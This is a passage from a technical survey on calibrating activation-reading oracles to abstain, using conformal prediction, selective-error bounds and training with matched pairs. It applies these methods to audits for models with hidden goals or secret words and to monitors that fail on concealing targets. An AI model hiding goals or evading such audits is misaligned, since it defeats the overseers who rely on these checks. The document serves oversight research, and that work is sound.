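We shouldn't expect such answer rates from an oracle that is right less than half the time. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that a useful cut-off exists. If the score ranks items badly, the final bound can be far from the target.

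### When agreement doesn't mean that an answer is there

Agreement between samples is evidence for an answer only if wrong answers tend to differ from each other. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample (15 in the study's tests), even if the wording varies. Because these errors have full agreement, any agreement cut-off that removes them also removes every other answer.

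These errors are common in some settings. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on a set of hard science questions when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The exact figure is uncertain because the students who collected the samples didn't record the model version.

Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, this probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49. A cut-off tuned on a reader that answers directly may therefore be too low for one that reasons first.

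Items where the information is absent are harder to handle, because stock answers would probably pass even a confidence cut-off of 1.0. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, for example, the oracle answered "10" to every arithmetic problem. Bersia and Gaintseva found blind spots in oracles trained on a concealing model, and they warn that such an oracle's uncertainty "is not a usable alarm" because the oracle stays confident when it fails.

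A small false answer rate is enough to spoil the filter if most targets have nothing to hide. Let $\pi$ be the share of targets with a secret. On those targets, the reader has an answer rate $a$ and a selective error $e_1$, and on the rest it has a false answer rate $f$. Its overall selective error is then

$$R = \frac{\pi a e_1 + (1-\pi) f}{\pi a + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The next table uses the agreement filter's figures, $a = 19.4\%$ and $e_1 = 5.7\%$. The values of $f$ are assumptions because the secret-word game can't supply them.

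| False answer rate on empty targets | Selective error if half of the targets have a secret | Selective error if 5% have one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 14% |
| 1% | 10% | 52% |
| 10% | 38% | 91% |
| 100% | 85% | 99% |

At a base rate of 5%, keeping the overall error below 10% requires a false answer rate of no more than about 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require about 6,100 empty items with no false answers. A limit of 1% is more realistic and requires only 299 such items. About half of the answers would then be wrong, but an auditor might still accept that when only one model in twenty has a secret.

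A threshold should meet two limits, one on the selective error when the information is present and one on the false answer rate when it is absent. The tester can use the same binomial formula to prove that the threshold meets each limit. Pooling the two kinds of item gives a single error rate that holds only for the proportions of each kind in the test set.

### What "yes", "no" and "unknown" imply in an audit

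An auditor might ask of each model, "Does this model have a hidden goal?" For a yes-or-no question like this, Chow's rule has the reader answer "yes" if the probability of a hidden goal is above $1-c$, "no" if it is below $c$, and "unknown" in between. This assumes that a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are equally bad, which is unlikely in an audit. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) reviews methods that set the two cut-offs separately.

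Suppose a full manual investigation always reveals whether a model has a hidden goal, and an auditor assigns it a loss of 1. Holding back a harmless model has a loss of 5, and releasing a model with a hidden goal has a loss of 50. If $p$ is the probability of a hidden goal, the expected loss is $5(1-p)$ for holding the model back, $50p$ for releasing it, and 1 for investigating. Holding it back without an investigation has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is above 80%, and releasing it does when $p$ is below 2%. Between 2% and 80%, the auditor should investigate.

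Now assume that 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal and that the reader replies as follows.

| | "Yes" | "No" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a hidden goal (50) | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Models without one (950) | 19 | 741 | 190 |
| Probability of a hidden goal after this reply | 51% | 0.7% | 12% |
| Expected cost of holding the model back | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Expected cost of releasing it | 25.6 | 0.3 | 5.8 |
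| Cheapest action | Investigate | Release | Investigate |

A "yes" from the reader raises the probability that a model has a hidden goal from 5% to 51%, which is enough to justify investigating the model but not to conclude that it has one. A "no" lowers the probability to 0.7%. An "unknown" more than doubles it from the original 5%, because in this example the reader abstains on half of the models with a hidden goal and a fifth of the others.

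If the auditor treats "unknown" as "no", 30 of the 50 models with hidden goals are released instead of 5, and the total cost triples.

| Policy | Investigations | Hidden goals released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate after "yes" and "unknown" | 254 | 5 | 504 |
| Investigate after "yes" only | 39 | 30 | 1,539 |
| Investigate every model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Release every model | 0 | 50 | 2,500 |

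Filing "unknown" as "no" is therefore worse here than not using the reader at all and investigating everything.

How an "unknown" changes the probability depends on how often the reader abstains on each kind of model:

$$\frac{P(\text{goal} \mid \text{unknown})}{P(\text{no goal} \mid \text{unknown})} = \frac{P(\text{goal})}{P(\text{no goal})} \times \frac{P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{goal})}{P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{no goal})}.$$

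If the reader abstains equally often on models with and without a hidden goal, the probability of a hidden goal stays at 5%, and investigating is still cheaper than releasing. With these costs, releasing a model after an "unknown" makes sense only if the reader abstains less than 0.39 times as often on models with a hidden goal as on models without one.

*Activation oracles significantly underperform* describes oracles built from small models that were trained to have a quirk, either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. The oracles rarely identified the quirk. If such a reader learned to abstain when it failed, it could reply "unknown" most often for the models an auditor is looking for.

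The same test applies to a "no". Many Qwen-based oracles answer "No" by default, and if an oracle does so equally often for models with and without a hidden goal, its "no" leaves the probability of a hidden goal at 5%. To measure how informative either reply is, an auditor has to run the reader on models with planted goals and on comparable models without them.

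## Bounding the error rate with conformal methods

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure limits the errors among the answers that a reader gives. In conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, the reader instead returns a set of candidate answers, and the tester proves how often such sets contain the true one. The proof works for any model, however poor, because it uses only the order of scores on labelled items. The reader can then abstain whenever its set contains more than one candidate.

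### Split conformal prediction

The tester picks an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, such as 10%, and collects $n$ labelled calibration items that played no part in training the reader. The procedure, known as split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which is high when the answer $y$ fits the item $x$ badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the reader gives to $y$.
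2. Compute the score of the true answer for every calibration item.
3. Sort these $n$ scores from low to high and take the one at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new item, return every candidate whose score is no higher than the threshold: $C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}$.

With 99 calibration items and $\alpha = 10\%$, the rank is $\lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

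The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability: the calibration items and the new item could swap places without changing their joint distribution. Let $s_{n+1}$ be the score of the new item's true answer, and suppose that no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, $s_{n+1}$ is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all $n+1$ scores. The set contains the true answer exactly when $s_{n+1} \le \hat q$, which happens exactly when that rank is at most $k$. Therefore

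$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This probability, called the set coverage, is also at most $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$, so with many items it is only slightly above $1-\alpha$. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

If $k$ is larger than $n$, no score has that rank, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every candidate. This happens whenever $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$.

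The proof doesn't require a good score. A bad score is high for the true answers of many calibration items, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. The sets remain valid but become too large to be useful.

### The secret-word game with "no secret" as a label

To apply this to the secret-word game, a tester can add "no secret" to the 20 candidate words, which makes 21 labels. The calibration targets must then include models with no secret word.

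Each label needs a probability, but forced choice assigns probabilities only to the 20 words. To estimate the probability $p_0$ that a target hides nothing, the tester could train a small classifier on separate targets. Its inputs could be the oracle's confidence scores with and without activations. Each word's probability is then its forced-choice share multiplied by $1-p_0$.

Suppose the tester has 99 calibration targets and the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then contains every label with a probability of at least 15%, and the reader abstains unless exactly one label qualifies.

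| Most probable labels | Set | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| "moon" 80%, no secret 12% | {moon} | "moon" |
| "moon" 45%, no secret 35% | {moon, no secret} | "unknown" |
| No secret 78%, "gold" 10% | {no secret} | "This model has no secret word" |
| No label above 14% | Empty | "unknown" |

The second row is the case that forced choice can't express.

The guarantee assumes that if a target has a secret, the secret is on the list. If a new target hides "river" and the list doesn't contain that word, no set can include the true answer. Calibration on targets whose words are all on the list can't detect this failure.

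The tester must also keep the calibration items on which the oracle failed. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which builds conformal sets from a classifier's internal representations, warns that filtering calibration items by correctness breaks exchangeability. Torrielli and colleagues got empty output in 14% of generations on Qwen3.6-27B. Dropping those samples would make the threshold too strict for new targets, where the oracle will fail just as often.

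### What 90% set coverage guarantees

A set coverage of 90% means that 90% of the sets contain the true label over many repetitions, each with fresh calibration items and a fresh target. It does not mean that 90% of the answers given are right.

Suppose the reader returns a set of labels for each of 1,000 targets, and 300 of those sets contain a single label. About 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the true label. If all the misses fall among the single-label sets, about 100 of those 300 answers are wrong.

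| | Set contains the true label | Set misses it |
|---|---|---|
| One label, so the reader answers | 200 | 100 |
| Several labels, so the reader abstains | 700 | 0 |

In general, with an answer rate of $\phi$,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{P(\text{answered and wrong})}{\phi} \le \frac{\alpha}{\phi}.$$

Misses tend to concentrate in the smaller prediction sets, because a set with five labels has more chances to include the true one than a set with one label. If the answer rate is no higher than $\alpha$, every answer could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

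To limit the selective error to 5% at an answer rate of 20%, the tester would have to set $\alpha$ to 1%. But a lower $\alpha$ makes the prediction sets larger, which reduces the answer rate and so loosens the bound again.

The 90% coverage is also an average over targets with and without a secret, so coverage could be perfect for targets with a secret and poor for those without one. Like any pooled error rate, the average holds only for the mix of targets in the calibration set.

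Calibrating each class separately, which *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* also describes, solves both problems. The tester computes one threshold for "no secret" from empty targets, with a miss rate of $\alpha_0$, and another for words from targets that hide one. If the reader names a word for an empty target, its set must have left out "no secret". That happens for at most a share $\alpha_0$ of empty targets, so

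$$\text{false answer rate} \le \alpha_0.$$

This guarantee holds for any proportion of empty targets in the audit, provided that the new empty targets are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. It is the most useful guarantee that split conformal prediction offers someone building an abstaining reader.

Setting a threshold that limits the false answer rate to 1% takes 99 empty targets with the conformal method, compared with 299 with the binomial method. The conformal method needs fewer targets because its guarantee is weaker. It averages over possible calibration sets, while the binomial bound holds with 95% confidence for the tester's own set. With 99 targets, the conformal threshold is the largest of the 99 scores. The false answer rate at that threshold exceeds 1% if all 99 scores fell in the lower 99% of the distribution, which has a probability of $0.99^{99}$, or 37%. If the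 threshold is the largest of 299 scores, the probability is 5%.

### Why selective error is harder to bound

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from missed labels to other losses. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration item $i$ when the system runs at caution level $\lambda$. The loss must never exceed some maximum $B$, and more caution must never increase it. The tester picks the lowest level at which

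$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat R_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ items. The second term reserves room for the new item to have the worst possible loss. The average over all $n+1$ items is then at most $\alpha$, and by exchangeability the new item's expected loss is no higher than that. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, the rule is the same as split conformal prediction.

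Suppose the loss is 1 when the reader answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. With 99 items and a limit of 5%, the rule allows at most four wrong answers, because $(4+1)/100 = 5\%$. This limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer.

Selective error doesn't meet the conditions, because more caution can increase it. If a reader gives ten answers and the only wrong one is a stock answer with the highest confidence, the selective error is 10%. Raising the confidence cut-off until two answers remain increases it to 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition that more caution never increases the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the tester sets.

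Selective error can still be written as an average loss, where a wrong answer counts as 1, a right answer as 0 and an "unknown" as $\alpha$. The average is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective error is at most $\alpha$. When the cut-off passes the confidence of a right answer, that answer becomes an "unknown" and its loss rises from 0 to $\alpha$, so more caution still increases the loss on questions the reader would have answered correctly.

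One repair replaces each item's loss at a given cut-off with its largest loss at that cut-off or any higher one. This fails here because every right answer becomes "unknown" at a high enough cut-off, so its replaced loss is $\alpha$ at every cut-off. The average then can't fall below $\alpha$, and adding $B/(n+1)$ puts it over the limit, so the reader would abstain on everything. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with one that applies the same replacement to the average loss instead of to each item's loss. The second version gives lower loss estimates, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many calibration items.

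A newer result drops the replacement. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, takes the lowest cut-off at which the selective error on the calibration set is at most $\alpha$, and then bounds how much worse a new item can do. The bound depends on stability. Let $K$ be the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which the cut-off moves when the tester removes one item. The penalty is

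$$\beta = \frac{2\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

If the score ranks answers well, the running error rate crosses the limit cleanly and $K$ is small. But if the error rate stays near the limit over a long stretch of the ranking, removing one item can move the cut-off far. The tester can estimate $\mathbb{E}[K]$ by resampling the calibration set.

The paper gives the resulting limit on selective error as $\alpha + \beta$. However, $\beta$ bounds an average over all items, including those on which the reader abstains, so the penalty among answered items should be $\beta/\phi$, where $\phi$ is the answer rate. The difference is large for a reader that seldom answers. If $\alpha = 10\%$, $\mathbb{E}[K] = 5$ and the answer rate is 20%, then with 1,000 items $\beta$ is 0.9 percentage points and the limit on selective error is 14.5%. With 100 items, the limit is about 55%, which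 is too high to be useful. The result also assumes that all confidence scores differ, so using agreement over ten replies as the score would require breaking ties at random.

No choice of method removes the need to abstain often when the reader is weak. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte: if a model is wrong at a rate $\mu$ when it answers everything, a distribution-free method with a limit of $\alpha$ must decline at least

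$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of all inputs. For selective error, this follows from supposing that every withheld answer is wrong. An oracle that names the secret word in 46.6% of samples has $\mu = 53.4\%$, so a 5% limit requires it to decline at least 51% of questions, even with a perfect confidence score.

### Answers in free text

An open question such as "What is this model's hidden goal?" has no list of 21 labels to choose from. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal risk control to open questions. Gemini Pro gives its most likely response and then ten more at a higher temperature. The same model is then prompted to count how many of the ten match the first, and the system abstains if the count is below a calibrated cut-off.

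The method bounds the share of all questions that the system answers incorrectly. With a limit of 10% and 3,200 calibration items from a set of questions about people's daily schedules, the average test error was 8.2% and the system abstained 11.7% of the time. When the score was the log-probability of the response, the error was similar, at 8.4%, but the system abstained 21.9% of the time. Many answers in this set are long, so the probability of an exact string is a poor basis for deciding when to abstain.

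At such high answer rates, a limit on the error over all questions is close to a limit on selective error. If 8.2% of all questions get a wrong answer, 9.3% of the answers given are wrong. For a reader that answers only 20% of questions, the same 10% limit would allow half of its answers to be wrong.

The labels are harder to get than in the secret-word game, because each calibration question needs a reference answer and the tester needs a match function to check whether a response agrees with it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked three such functions by hand on 100 responses from the schedule questions. A standard word-overlap score made 45 mistakes, a version that counts only the reference's words made 13, and a language model's similarity rating made 4 after they tuned its cut-off. From this they conclude that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured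 one.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* studies the same weakness in systems that turn questions into database queries, where the "oracle" is the program that checks a query by running it. A lenient check can accept a wrong query, and the conformal certificate then bounds only the errors that the check detects. The same check also groups the sampled queries used to compute the system's confidence, so the confidence scores aren't independent of the correctness labels. An auditor has the same problem when using one judge model both to measure agreement between a reader's replies and to grade them.

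Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, make an answer less specific instead of withholding it. GPT-4 writes a response and splits it into claims. Each claim gets a confidence score, for example the number of times it reappears in five alternative responses, and the system deletes all claims below a threshold. The nonconformity score of a calibration response is the lowest threshold at and above which all remaining claims are correct. If the claims score 5 (right), 3 (wrong) and 2 (right), the threshold has to be just above 3, which also deletes the correct claim that scored 2. The final threshold is the nonconformity score at the usual conformal rank among the calibration responses.

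The method guarantees that, with probability $1-\alpha$, a new response contains no wrong claims. A response with every claim deleted counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the response is useful. On short biographies, deleting about half of the claims raised the share of fully correct responses from about 25% to 80%. On questions from Google users, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

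Mohri and Hashimoto themselves labelled the claims in 50 responses from each of three datasets, because they had found many errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. They then split each dataset in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The share of correct responses was close to the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points.

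An average guarantee can also hide differences between prompts. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that easy prompts may have more coverage than promised and hard ones less. An exact guarantee for every prompt is impossible with finite data unless one makes strong assumptions, so the method aims for coverage across groups that the tester defines by chosen features of the prompt. For an activation reader, these features could include the layer or the type of question, but the guarantee does not extend to groups the tester did not define.

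*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop a model from reasoning about questions that have no answer. Its method counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the model's reasoning and stops the model when these become too frequent. Calibration uses only answerable questions, since nobody can list every way a question might be unanswerable. The method therefore bounds how often the system stops on an answerable question, but not how often it fails to stop on an unanswerable one.

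To bound how often an activation reader abstains on questions it could have answered, a tester can calibrate on items where the information is present. Calibrating on items where the information is absent instead bounds how often the reader gives false answers.

| Method | What it bounds | Labels for calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Chance that the set misses the true answer | The true answer, from a fixed list |
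| Split conformal prediction by class | The same chance within each class, which can limit the false answer rate | Enough targets of each class |
| Conformal abstention | Share of all questions that get a wrong answer | Reference answers and a checked match function |
| Risk control for selective error (Angelopoulos) | Share of given answers that are wrong, with a penalty for instability | Right or wrong for each answer |
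| Conformal factuality | Chance that any remaining claim is wrong | Right or wrong for each claim |
| Conformal early stopping (Xie and colleagues) | Chance of stopping on an answerable question | Answerable questions only |

### Six thousand samples from twenty words

The conformal proof doesn't apply to an auditor's next target when the calibration samples come from the published secret-word data. The data contain enough samples for $\alpha = 1\%$, since with $n = 6{,}000$ the rank is 5,941, well below $n$. But those samples come from only 20 words, and the 300 samples for each word share a target model. The next target will be a different model with a different secret, so its samples aren't exchangeable with those from the 20 known targets.

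Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 300 samples for a word have the same nonconformity score, so the data contain only 20 distinct values. In sorted order, the hardest word occupies ranks 5,701 to 6,000. The threshold is the score at rank 5,941, so it equals the hardest word's score. A new word is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21 words, so its score exceeds the threshold with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. The tester would report a miss rate of 1% when the true rate is almost five times as high. In real data, scores also vary within a word, so the error would be different, but more samples of the same words still can't make up for missing words.

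The valid calculation uses one case per word. With $n = 20$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the rank is $\lceil 21 \times 0.95 \rceil = 20$, so the threshold is the highest score. With $\alpha = 4\%$, the rank is 21, which exceeds the number of scores, so the set has to contain every label. An informative set therefore can't guarantee more than $20/21$, or 95.2%, coverage with 20 cases. In general, an informative set requires $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$.

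| Guaranteed set coverage | Fewest independent targets |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

At each of these minimums, the threshold is the score of the single hardest target, so one word that the oracle can't read may make nearly every set too large to give an answer.

The extra samples can still make each case less noisy if the tester averages the oracle's label probabilities over all 300 samples from a target and computes one score from the average. Alternatively, the tester can take the highest nonconformity score among the 300. Xie and colleagues do the equivalent for reasoning, which they check every 250 tokens. Each calibration text contributes only its maximum score, so the guarantee jointly covers all checks on a new text. For a reader, it would jointly cover all 300 questions put to a new target. Both methods give one score per target, so $n$ is still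 20.

The limit is even tighter for "no secret". The original chat model counts as one target, no matter how many messages the tester sends it. If it is the only empty target, the highest coverage for that label is $1/2$. Making 99 control copies would take about 200 GPU hours, at about two hours each.

### Conformal methods on probes

No published study appears to have applied a conformal method to an activation reader. The closest work applies them to probes.

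Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, train linear probes on a model's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict what the model will do, such as which option it will choose or whether it will refuse. The probes defer when their confidence is low. On 27 classification datasets, using the probes' confident predictions in place of written reasoning reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

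Ashok and May quote the conformal guarantee but use a different rule for their probes. They choose the lowest cut-off at which at least 90% of a probe's confident predictions on held-out items are right. This rule tunes selective accuracy on a sample without correcting for the sample's size. Nine right predictions out of ten would satisfy it, although the 95% interval for the true accuracy would run from 56% to nearly 100%. In tests, accuracy was usually close to the 90% target, but on one task, predicting whether the model would follow a required output format, it fell as low as 84%.

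Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, come closer to the problem of absent information. They use activations from 16 open models to classify statements as true, false or neither. The "neither" statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", are about invented things, so no model can have learned whether they are true.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train three of their probes only to separate true from false. They add conformal sets to these probes and label a statement "neither" unless its set contains exactly one of the two answers. This is the same abstention rule as in the secret-word example, but without a label for the missing case. These probes often confidently label invented statements "true" or "false". Two probes trained with "neither" as a third class do much better, and one of them uses no conformal method. The improvement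 therefore seems to come from training on examples of missing information, which a conformal threshold can't replace.

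## Training a reader to say "unknown"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes recognized invented statements much better once their training data included some. A developer could try the same with an activation reader, by fine-tuning it on absent-information items whose correct answer is "unknown". No published work appears to have done this. Jakkli and colleagues recommend training oracles to admit uncertainty, but they leave it to future work. The procedure therefore has to draw on readers trained for other purposes and on ordinary language models trained to abstain. It has five steps:

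1. Choose absent-information items whose construction guarantees that the answer is missing.
2. Pair each of them with an item where the same question does have an answer.
3. Set the share of absent items in the training data.
4. Choose a loss or reward under which "unknown" is the best reply when the answer is missing.
5. Check whether the reader has learned a shortcut instead.

### Building matched pairs

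The safest examples for teaching a reader to say "unknown" use real activations, either from a target model that never learned the fact or from a point in the text before a randomly drawn fact appears. Each one needs a matching example in which the answer is present and as little else as possible is different.

One way to build a pair is to adapt the swimming-pool problem that Jakkli and colleagues used. The complete version gives a length of 25 metres, and the incomplete version doesn't. As in their test, the reader receives the activations of identical words in both cases. When asked "What length does the problem give?", the reader should answer "25 metres" for the complete version and "unknown" for the incomplete one. For training, the incomplete version should state something unrelated, such as the color of the tiles, instead of the floor area, because 250 square metres makes 25 metres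 a good guess.

The developer also has to check that the answer can be read from the activations that are supposed to contain it. If it can't, the label "25 metres" trains the reader to guess. If a simple probe can recover the length from those activations, the information is there for the reader to learn from.

Pairs for facts that a target learned in fine-tuning can span different targets. For example, two copies of a model could each learn one fact about an invented person.

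| Question about Gravos Brixuna | Target 1, which learned only his country | Target 2, which learned only his sport |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is he from? | "Veloria" | "unknown" |
| What is his favorite sport? | "unknown" | "Zephyrball" |

Each question and each target appears once with an answer and once with "unknown", so the reader can't predict the label from either one alone. It could still memorize the four combinations, so the test has to use new people and new targets. A third target should learn a different country for the same person. If every target that learned his country learned Veloria, the reader could learn that fact from its own training and repeat it for a target that never learned it, as Li and colleagues' reader seems to have done.

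Some items contain the answer in a form that the current reader can't extract. R-Tuning, a method for ordinary language models, would label these "I don't know", because it tests the model on the training questions and marks those it gets wrong. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) likewise build training data from what a particular model can and cannot reliably generate, and train it to abstain fully or partly on what it cannot. Zhang and colleagues point out that R-Tuning's labels take a lot of resources to collect and apply only to the version of the model that produced them. The labels would also teach a reader to reply "unknown" about a concealed word that a better reader could find. Keeping items with hard-to-extract answers out of supervised training avoids this problem.

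### Shortcuts and how pairing blocks them

In training, "unknown" is the correct answer when the information is absent. If some other feature of the training examples coincides with absence and is easier to detect, the reader will probably learn to say "unknown" in response to that feature instead.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* how badly this kind of training can go. They collected 1,636 answerable questions about videos of household scenes and had people write another 1,636 that call for abstention, for instance because the video doesn't show the answer. Fine-tuning a vision-language model to abstain on the second kind raised its accuracy at telling the two kinds apart from 60% to almost 87%, but the model hardly needed the videos to do this.

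| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and the right video, fine-tuned model | 86.5% |
| Question and random images, fine-tuned model | 85.9% |
| Question only, fine-tuned model | 86.5% |
| Question only, simple classifier based on word counts | 85.9% |

Certain words, such as "who" and "design", largely determined whether the fine-tuned model abstained. It also gave the same reply to the same question in different scenes, even when only one scene contained the answer. A reader could fail in the same way if "What is the secret word?" appeared only with targets that have one, and "What is the house number?" only with activations that lack it. If every question appears equally often with and without an answer, its wording contains no information about the label.

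Vector length is another possible shortcut. Activation oracles rescale every activation before adding it, which removes information about its original length. LatentQA readers receive the raw vector, as Zhao and colleagues note in their comparison of methods, so they could learn that unusually short or long vectors mean "unknown". Taking both activations in a pair from the same layer and the same kind of token removes most of the difference in length, and rescaling them to equal length removes the rest.

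However, a rescaled random vector still doesn't look like a real activation. Bersia and Gaintseva found that structure shared by all assistant responses dominates the raw activations in their setting, and a random vector lacks this structure. A reader trained on random vectors can learn to say "unknown" to anything that doesn't resemble an activation. It would still invent answers for real activations, which are the only inputs an auditor will give it.

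| Shortcut | How it arises | Pairing that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | Some questions occur only in absent items | Ask each question equally often with and without an answer |
| Vector length | Absent items use unusually short or long vectors | Use the same layer and token position, then equalize lengths |
| Strange-looking activation | Absent items use random or zero vectors | Use real activations in both items |
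| Change of topic | Absent items use activations from an unrelated text | Keep the text and remove only the requested detail |
| Recognizing the target | All absent items come from the original model | Cross the facts over between fine-tuned targets |
| Memorized answer | A person has the same country in every target | Give different targets different facts |

The change of topic is easy to overlook. If the activation comes from a soup recipe and the question is about Alice's landlord, the reader only has to detect that the topics differ. That is useful, but it doesn't help when the question asks for the landlord's name and the activation comes from a conversation about him that never mentions it.

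Two easy checks can reveal the remaining shortcuts. Before training, the developer can fit a word-count classifier on the questions alone. It should predict the label no better than chance. After training, the developer can count a pair as correct only if the reader gives the answer for one activation and "unknown" for the other. A reader that ignores the activations gives the same reply to both, so it gets no pair right, although it may score 50% on single items.

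Training on "unknown" can also make a reader worse at reporting information that is present, and these checks don't detect that. The oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on a concealing target became worse at naming its hidden word, although nobody had labelled that word as something to leave out. If an absent item pairs activations from a model that hides "leaf" with a question about something else, the reader may learn to ignore "leaf" along with everything else in those activations. The developer should therefore test the reader on the secrets of its own training targets before and after the abstention training.

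### How many absent items to include

The usual training loss, $-\log p(a \mid v, q)$, is lowest when the probability the reader assigns to "unknown" equals the share of absent items (those where the information is not present) among the training items it cannot tell apart. If half the items are absent and the activation gives no clue about which ones, the reader should assign 50% to "unknown". The share of absent items in the training data therefore affects how cautious the reader becomes.

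If the share in an audit is different, the developer can correct for this without retraining. Let $u$ be the reader's probability for "unknown", $\pi$ the share of absent items in training and $\pi'$ the share in the audit. The corrected probability $u'$ satisfies

$$\frac{u'}{1-u'} = \frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a reader trained on equal shares of present and absent items assigns "unknown" a probability $u$ of 40% for some activation. If 95% of the models in the audit contain no hidden information, the odds of "unknown" are multiplied by 19, from 0.67 to about 12.7, and the probability becomes 93%. If only 5% contain none, the probability falls to about 3%. This correction assumes that $u$ is calibrated and that the absent items in the audit resemble those in training.

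The share of unanswerable questions has a stronger effect in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own replies and learns from a score for each. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small models on questions about facts that change over time, such as who held a post in a given year. In the original data, 12.4% of the easier questions had no answer, and the model rarely abstained. When they raised the share to 50%, it abstained every time.

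Their reward may explain this. A correct "No Answer" earns 1 point, a right answer earns up to 2 points, and everything else earns nothing. A model that can't yet tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones averages $q$ points if it always abstains, where $q$ is the share of unanswerable questions, and $(1-q)s$ points if it always answers, where $s$ is its average score on the answerable ones. At $q = 12.4\%$, always answering scores higher once $s$ exceeds 0.14, which takes very little skill. At $q = 50\%$, $s$ must exceed 1, which roughly means getting more than half of the answerable questions exactly right. A small model early in training was probably below that level.

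Matched pairs make the share 50% within the paired questions, so a reader could fail in the same way. Supervised training on the pairs should come before any reinforcement learning, so that the reader can already tell the two kinds apart. The pairs don't have to make up all the data. Bauer and colleagues recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks, because when they trained oracles on one task after another, the oracles forgot the tasks left out of the current stage.

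### A reward that makes "unknown" worth saying

Even a reader with perfect probabilities may still answer when a user would want it to abstain. Suppose it gives "moon" 45%, "unknown" 40% and all other words 15%. It prints "moon", the most likely reply, although it's more likely wrong than right. The loss trains the reader to estimate how likely each reply is, without accounting for how bad a mistake would be.

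*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary language models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. The paper compares this to an exam in which students lose nothing by bluffing.

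Suppose a benchmark gives one point for each correct answer and none for anything else. One model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and declines the rest. Another knows the same 60 and guesses the other 40, getting 10 right. The second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 30 false answers. A developer who selects models by this score will choose the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. The secret-word game grades activation oracles the same way, since it counts "unknown" as a wrong word.

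Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and to subtract points for mistakes:

| Reply | Points |
|---|---|
| Right answer | $1$ |
| "Unknown" | $0$ |
| Wrong answer | $-\dfrac{t}{1-t}$ |

An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

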